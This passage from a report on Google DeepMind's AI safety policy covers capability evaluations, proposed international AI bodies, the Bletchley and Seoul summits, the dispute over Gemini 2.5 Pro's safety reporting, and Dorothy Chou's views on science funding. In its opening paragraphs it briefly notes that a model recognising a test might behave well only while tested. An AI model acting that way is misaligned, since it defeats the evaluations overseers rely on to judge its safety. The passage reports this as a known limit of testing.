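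The results would affect decisions at every stage. Before a large training run, developers would test smaller or earlier models for warning signs. They would keep testing during training, and could delay the run, change the training method or stop. If the finished model had the abilities needed to cause extreme harm, they would treat it as highly dangerous even if it had so far behaved well. They could then release it only with strong protection against misuse and good evidence from the alignment tests. Developers would release models gradually, keep testing them afterwards and report their findings to outsiders.

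The paper acknowledges weaknesses in the tests. Testers can miss an ability they did not think to look for, or one that appears only when somebody connects the model to other software. A model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. Passing could also give a company too much confidence in a dangerous product. Alignment tests are the harder of the two kinds, because good answers, however many, do not prove that a model will behave well in a situation nobody tried.

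The approach is hard to reconcile with Google's argument to the Commission the year before. Google had said that general-purpose systems are not high-risk in themselves, whereas Shevlane and his co-authors would judge a model dangerous on its abilities alone, before any customer had chosen a use. The two views are compatible if only a few very capable models are dangerous in themselves and the ordinary risks depend on use. Even then, lawmakers would have a good reason to put some duties on the makers of the most capable models.

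### Four international bodies

In July a second group, led by Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind, published *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). One of its authors was Rumman Chowdhury, who had run Twitter's bias contest. They proposed four possible bodies and set out what might go wrong with each:

- **A Commission on Frontier AI** would bring experts together to agree on what the technology can do and how dangerous it is, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. It would have much less settled science to draw on, and governments might politicise its work.
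- **An Advanced AI Governance Organisation** would set international standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps check that they comply. The technology might change faster than the standards, and the countries with the leading laboratories might refuse to take part.
- **A Frontier AI Collaborative** would be a partnership of governments and companies to give poorer countries access to advanced AI. Many of those countries lack the computing infrastructure and trained staff to benefit fully, and wider access could also spread dangerous abilities.
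- **An AI Safety Project** would give a large group of safety researchers computing power and access to advanced models. It might draw those researchers away from the companies that need them, and companies might not want to hand over their models.

Hassabis called for something similar in an interview with the Guardian that October. He wanted to start with a body like the IPCC and hoped for an equivalent of CERN, the European physics laboratory, to do safety research. Eventually there might be a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He said the world had taken too long to respond to climate change and must not repeat that delay with AI. The order is politically realistic, since governments accept expert reports much more readily than inspectors, but it also means that the body with power over companies like his would come last.

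### The summit at Bletchley Park

The British government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before the summit, and Google DeepMind did so in late October. The company described its work in areas including evaluation, security and the misuse of its models. Anthropic had already committed to specific safety measures once its models reached defined levels of capability. Google DeepMind had no comparable framework until 2024.

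The summit took place on 1 and 2 November. On 8 November Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had been Sunak's representative for the summit, told MPs what it had achieved (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). All 28 countries present, including the US and China, had signed the Bletchley Declaration, a shared statement on what frontier AI is and what risks it brings. They had also agreed to a report on the state of the science, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would chair. Two more summits would follow.

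Under the agreement that affected Google DeepMind most, nine leading AI companies would work with governments to test their next generation of models for the most extreme risks before releasing them. The governments were those of the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore and South Korea. Clifford said companies should not do this testing alone because they do not know enough about the worst biological and cyber threats, and because competition presses them to cut testing short. He said OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious rival, but would now be under great pressure to release its next model early.

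His second reason is also the main objection to the agreement. It was another voluntary commitment and gave governments no legal power to delay a release, so the commercial pressure he described still applied. China did not take part in the testing agreement. Clifford, who had helped run the summit, said there had been no dispute about this. He said the organisers had always meant to discuss intrusive security testing only among like-minded countries, and that Chinese companies did not serve Western customers. He acknowledged that countries still disagreed about whether companies should let anyone download a powerful model, which cannot be recalled once released.

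The Bletchley summit produced something like the first body that Ho and his co-authors had proposed, in the form of Bengio's report. Sunak also announced an AI Safety Institute to test models, but it belonged to the British government. The summit created no international organisation to set standards or check compliance.

Two weeks later, on 21 November, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice-president of research, gave Google DeepMind's own view to a House of Lords committee. The committee had opened an inquiry into large language models in July, as SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee launches inquiry into large language models* (2023) reported. Chou did not appear at this hearing or the Commons hearing in February. Her Bridges and Tech'ed Up interviews both came before the summit, so they do not show what she thought of it.

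In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Ghahramani welcomed the summit and called outside testing by a body such as the AI Safety Institute "incredibly valuable". He said AI was too important not to regulate, and "too important a technology not to regulate well". He favoured regulating it by sector, because rules for a self-driving car, for example, require knowledge of transport. He doubted that openness about a model's inner workings would help much, because he thought what mattered was how the finished product affects people.

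Jonas Andrulis, who ran the German AI company Aleph Alpha, gave evidence beside Ghahramani. He praised the Bletchley initiative and criticised the EU for regulating general-purpose models regardless of how they were used. Both men worked for companies that such rules would cover. Andrulis was less reassuring than Ghahramani about safety, telling the peers that researchers had some ideas about what could go wrong, but everyone agreed they were not completely sure they had it under control. When Baroness Fraser of Craigmaddie pressed Ghahramani on how soon companies and governments needed safety standards, he said he hoped the institute would be running quickly, but gave no date.

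## What became of these positions, 2024 to 2026

After the Bletchley summit, Chou spoke less about rules for AI and more about who should pay for science. Google continued to make safety promises, and in 2025 British politicians accused it of breaking one.

### The Public Engagement Lab

HRDAG, the human rights data group Chou advises, says her job as head of the Public Engagement Lab was to help shape how society "envisions and prepares for AI-enabled futures". No public list of the Lab's projects or results is known.

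The best-documented work of this kind is from 2023. Google DeepMind's *The Changing Landscape of AI* describes nine roundtables the company organised that year with civil society groups. Eimear Nolan and Rachel Foley, both policy and public engagement managers, wrote the report and thanked Chou for editorial support. They do not mention the Lab, though their job titles match the name of the team Chou led after the merger.

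The series followed two discussions about equitable AI that DeepMind held with the Aspen Institute in 2022. Each event had a different partner, which helped choose the participants. The Royal Society of Arts was the partner for the event on lifelong learning, for example, and Chatham House for the one on data. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, says in its own report that it hosted a virtual session on frontier AI in July 2023.

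Some participants' views contradicted the usual assumptions. According to Google DeepMind's summary, people in some parts of the world worried more about losing jobs than about AI safety. Groups that Western debates treat as likely to miss out on AI were often hopeful about it. Some people had good reasons to want their data left out altogether, as did the Māori speakers.

Google DeepMind's *What We Learned* acknowledges that generative AI dominated many of the conversations and that participants found it easier to agree about existing problems than about future ones. Nolan and Foley considered the connections people made one of the most important outcomes, but in their conclusions they name no decision that DeepMind changed as a result. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton had a more direct route to policymakers. According to Google DeepMind, the institute's working group sent recommendations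 on testing and access to models to a US government agency, and others on global governance to the United Nations.

DeepMind also returned to Central Saint Martins for a public exhibition. Students had nine weeks to build prototypes, and Google DeepMind's *Model Machines* lists an AI menopause companion, a tree-to-human translator and an AI confessional booth among them. DeepMind published no measure of what visitors learned from the exhibition.

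### The social contract and the biotech comparison

In 2024 Chou returned to the "renegotiation of the social contract" she had described two years earlier. Her fullest conversation on the subject that year was *Dorothy Chou*, an hour-long episode of the podcast Designing with AI. She and the host discussed making AI accessible to everyone, opposition to diversity programmes, and how to bring about change when people's needs seem to conflict with the business's. The last topic bears directly on whether a company can run public participation fairly, but the host's published notes list the topics without Chou's answers.

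In her 2026 interview with Existential Hope, Chou warned that AI companies were about to repeat a mistake the biotech industry had made in public engagement. The published summaries do not say which mistake. The obvious candidate is genetically modified food. British shops were selling it by 1996, but the government did not hold a national public debate, GM Nation?, until 2003, when many people had already decided against it. Companies had asked shoppers to accept a new technology that mainly benefited farmers and seed firms.

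If that is what Chou meant, it supports her earlier argument for talking to people before release. The comparison is imperfect, because many people have chosen to use chatbots and find them useful, whereas few shoppers asked for modified soya. But people can like a chatbot and still object when an employer or a hospital uses AI to make decisions about them.

### Who should pay for AI in science

Chou has published much more about research funding. She and Zoë Brammer, Google DeepMind's strategic foresight manager, made their main argument in *Rethinking AI for Science Funding*, an essay for Renaissance Philanthropy, an American organisation that builds philanthropic funds for research. They wrote that companies based on new science often need $5 million to $10 million just to reach a proof of concept. Most venture capitalists find that too slow and risky, and government funding often stops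 where commercial work begins. Chou and Brammer therefore want blended finance, in which different funders carry the risk at different stages.

In Renaissance Philanthropy's *Funding the Future of Science*, an interview with Tom Kalil, who runs the organisation, Chou explained what governments, philanthropists and venture capitalists should each fund. She said governments should pay for things that benefit everyone but no single investor can fully profit from, such as basic datasets, shared infrastructure and scientific training. They should also fund the earliest and least promising-looking projects, as the American defence research agency DARPA does. In her view, philanthropists should fund work that is too applied for a research grant but too uncertain for an investor, including laboratory tests of AI predictions. Venture capital becomes useful once the hypothesis is reasonably clear and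 the main question is whether a company can put it into practice.

The essay offers some evidence that this works. ARPA-E, the US government's energy research agency, has put about $2.9 billion into more than 475 projects, which later attracted over $7.6 billion from private investors. This shows that private money can follow public money, but some of it might have come anyway, since the agency tries to pick promising projects. Chou and Brammer also recommend advance market commitments, in which funders promise to buy a product if somebody makes it. In 2009 governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buying pneumococcal vaccines for poorer countries, which Chou and Brammer credit with saving an estimated 700,000 lives by 2020. But drug companies were already selling such a vaccine in rich countries. Promising to buy a discovery that nobody has made is much harder, because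 the buyer has to define success in advance.

Chou's model for success is AlphaFold, which she told Kalil depended on three conditions. The first was a well-defined problem with an agreed measure of progress. The measure came from CASP, a regular competition in which teams predict protein shapes that experimenters have worked out but not yet published. The second was a large supply of data from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scientists had been filling since 1971. The third was a research culture comfortable with long time horizons that ignored boundaries between disciplines. Chou thinks funders can create these conditions in fields such as genomics and materials research, where data exist but nobody has brought them together.

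That may be right, though the second condition took decades to meet. She also leaves out Google's money, which paid for years of computing and salaries before AlphaFold had any commercial use.

Chou called the distance between a prediction and a tested result a "reality gap". A molecule that looks promising on a screen still needs laboratories, materials and experiments that can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each. An AI system's errors can also carry over into the design of those experiments. Chou wants experimental scientists involved before the predictions arrive, and a shared database of negative results so that others can learn from them. She blamed the gap on incentives in universities and parts of the AI industry, where it is easier to write papers and give clean demonstrations by staying in simulation.

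Chou asked Existential Hope why investment in biotech was falling after DeepMind's work on AlphaFold had won a Nobel Prize, and said this was not rational. The gap also helps answer her question. Knowing a protein's shape is an early step towards a drug, and investors still have to pay for the laboratory work and clinical trials, most of which fail. They can reasonably invest elsewhere even if they admire AlphaFold. According to the same page, the AlphaFold work she is proudest of concerns Chagas disease and leishmaniasis, which are concentrated in poorer countries where drug companies have little to gain.

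Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm, has begun to fund projects along these lines. UCLPartners credits Chou with a key role in Google.org's AI for Science fund, which gave $20 million to 12 organisations. The recipients listed in Google's *We’re announcing the 12 recipients of our AI for Science fund* include a Ugandan institute that predicts how malaria parasites develop drug resistance and a Swiss centre that is putting fusion data into a common format. The average grant is about $1.7 million, well below what Chou and Brammer say a science company needs, although many recipients are universities or non-profits. The announcement describes plans, so it is too early to judge the results. A $30 million Impact Challenge followed, in partnership with Renaissance Philanthropy.

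A reader made the sharpest objection to blended finance in a comment below the essay. The reader pointed out that taxpayers funded the Protein Data Bank for decades, but the economic gains from AlphaFold go to Google. The same mix of grants and investment could produce a private monopoly or a shared resource, depending on who owns the results. The reader suggested holding the intellectual property in common and licensing it to a commercial operator, and said funders had to settle ownership at the start.

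DeepMind can partly answer this objection, since it gave away the code for AlphaFold 2 and some 200 million predicted structures. But in 2024 it at first withheld the code for AlphaFold 3 and then released it only for non-commercial use, while Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that Hassabis founded, used the technology to develop drugs. Chou and Brammer want publicly funded data and tools to be licensed so that start-ups can build on them commercially, and Google expects its 12 recipients to produce open-source datasets. The objection still stands, because none of this obliges a company that trains a model on public data to share the model or the profits.

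Although her subject has changed, Chou is still concerned about who benefits from AI. She still thinks markets neglect useful work, and she now gives governments a larger role in correcting that. But the funding pieces contain nothing about guardrails or when to release a product, and little about the participation gap. When Kalil asked how to choose the "grand challenges" that funders should support, Chou looked for problems suited to AI, scientists willing to share data, and a difficult but affordable way to test the results. She did not include a role for patients or the wider public in making the choice.

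### The Seoul commitments and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Chou has made no known public statement about Google's later safety promises. Google made the most important of these at the AI Seoul Summit, the successor to the Bletchley Park summit. The day before the Seoul summit opened, Google DeepMind (2024) called for "a common, global approach to frontier AI safety".

On 21 May 2024 Google and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks that set out the level at which severe risks would become intolerable and how they would keep their models below it. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep it below that level, and to be open about how they applied the frameworks and how far outsiders, including governments, took part in testing. Google had published its first framework four days earlier. The promises were more precise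 than those of 2023, but they were still voluntary, and each company set its own limits.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public on 25 March 2025 and labelled it experimental. About three weeks later it published a short model card, a document describing a model's tests and limitations, and at the end of April it published a fuller one. People therefore used the model for weeks before outsiders could read much about its safety.

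In June an MP asked whether the technology secretary would discuss the Seoul commitments with Google. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied on 2 July that the government expected all signatories to keep their commitments. She said the AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, was in ongoing discussions with the main developers. She also welcomed Google's latest framework, which covered the risk of models deceiving people, and Google's plans to publish safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use (Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), a copy of the official record).

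A second question was what assessment the government had made of Google's compliance in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 7 July Clark gave the same answer word for word, according to Parallel Parliament, without mentioning the model or any assessment.

In August, about 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google of violating the commitments. Fortune reported the charge as a "breach of trust". Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that outside testers, including the AI Security Institute, had checked the model. This reply addressed whether the model had been tested, but the complaint was mainly about when Google made the results public.

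Google could argue that the Seoul text set no deadline for a report on each model, which makes a strict breach difficult to prove. But calling a release experimental does not reduce the risk to people who can already use the model, and a safety report is much less useful once they have access. The politicians had the better argument about the promise's purpose. The minister's answers also show that the government was prepared to do little about it in public.

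### Google DeepMind's policy in 2025 and 2026

The EU's final AI Act put duties on the companies that make general-purpose models, an approach Google had opposed. These duties, with extra ones for the most capable models, began to apply in August 2025. Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with them, but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. Hassabis called for "smart regulation" in 2025, which is close to what Ghahramani had told the Lords two years earlier, but the phrase doesn't specify which duties a company should have to accept.

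Google DeepMind's relations with the British government grew closer despite the Gemini dispute. In December 2025 the two announced a partnership that included more joint research with the AI Security Institute. Fortune (2025) reported that the researchers would study how AI models reach decisions and how AI might affect jobs and chatbot users' mental health.

In February 2026 Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government in the Lords, said the company would give the institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). This is very similar to the promise of June 2023, and it is still unclear from the wording whether the institute will see each model before release. Asked also about accountability at an automated materials science laboratory announced alongside the partnership, she replied that it was an independent Google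 DeepMind project that the government was not involved in running.

In June 2026, Owen Larter, DeepMind's policy head, discussed the laboratory's wider approach with the law scholar Kevin Frazier (Frazier and Larter (2026), in *Scaling Laws*). They covered partnerships with national governments, the Frontier Model Forum and coordination between countries after a recent US-China summit. They also discussed how to get more people and organisations to use AI, which is both a commercial and a policy aim for Google.
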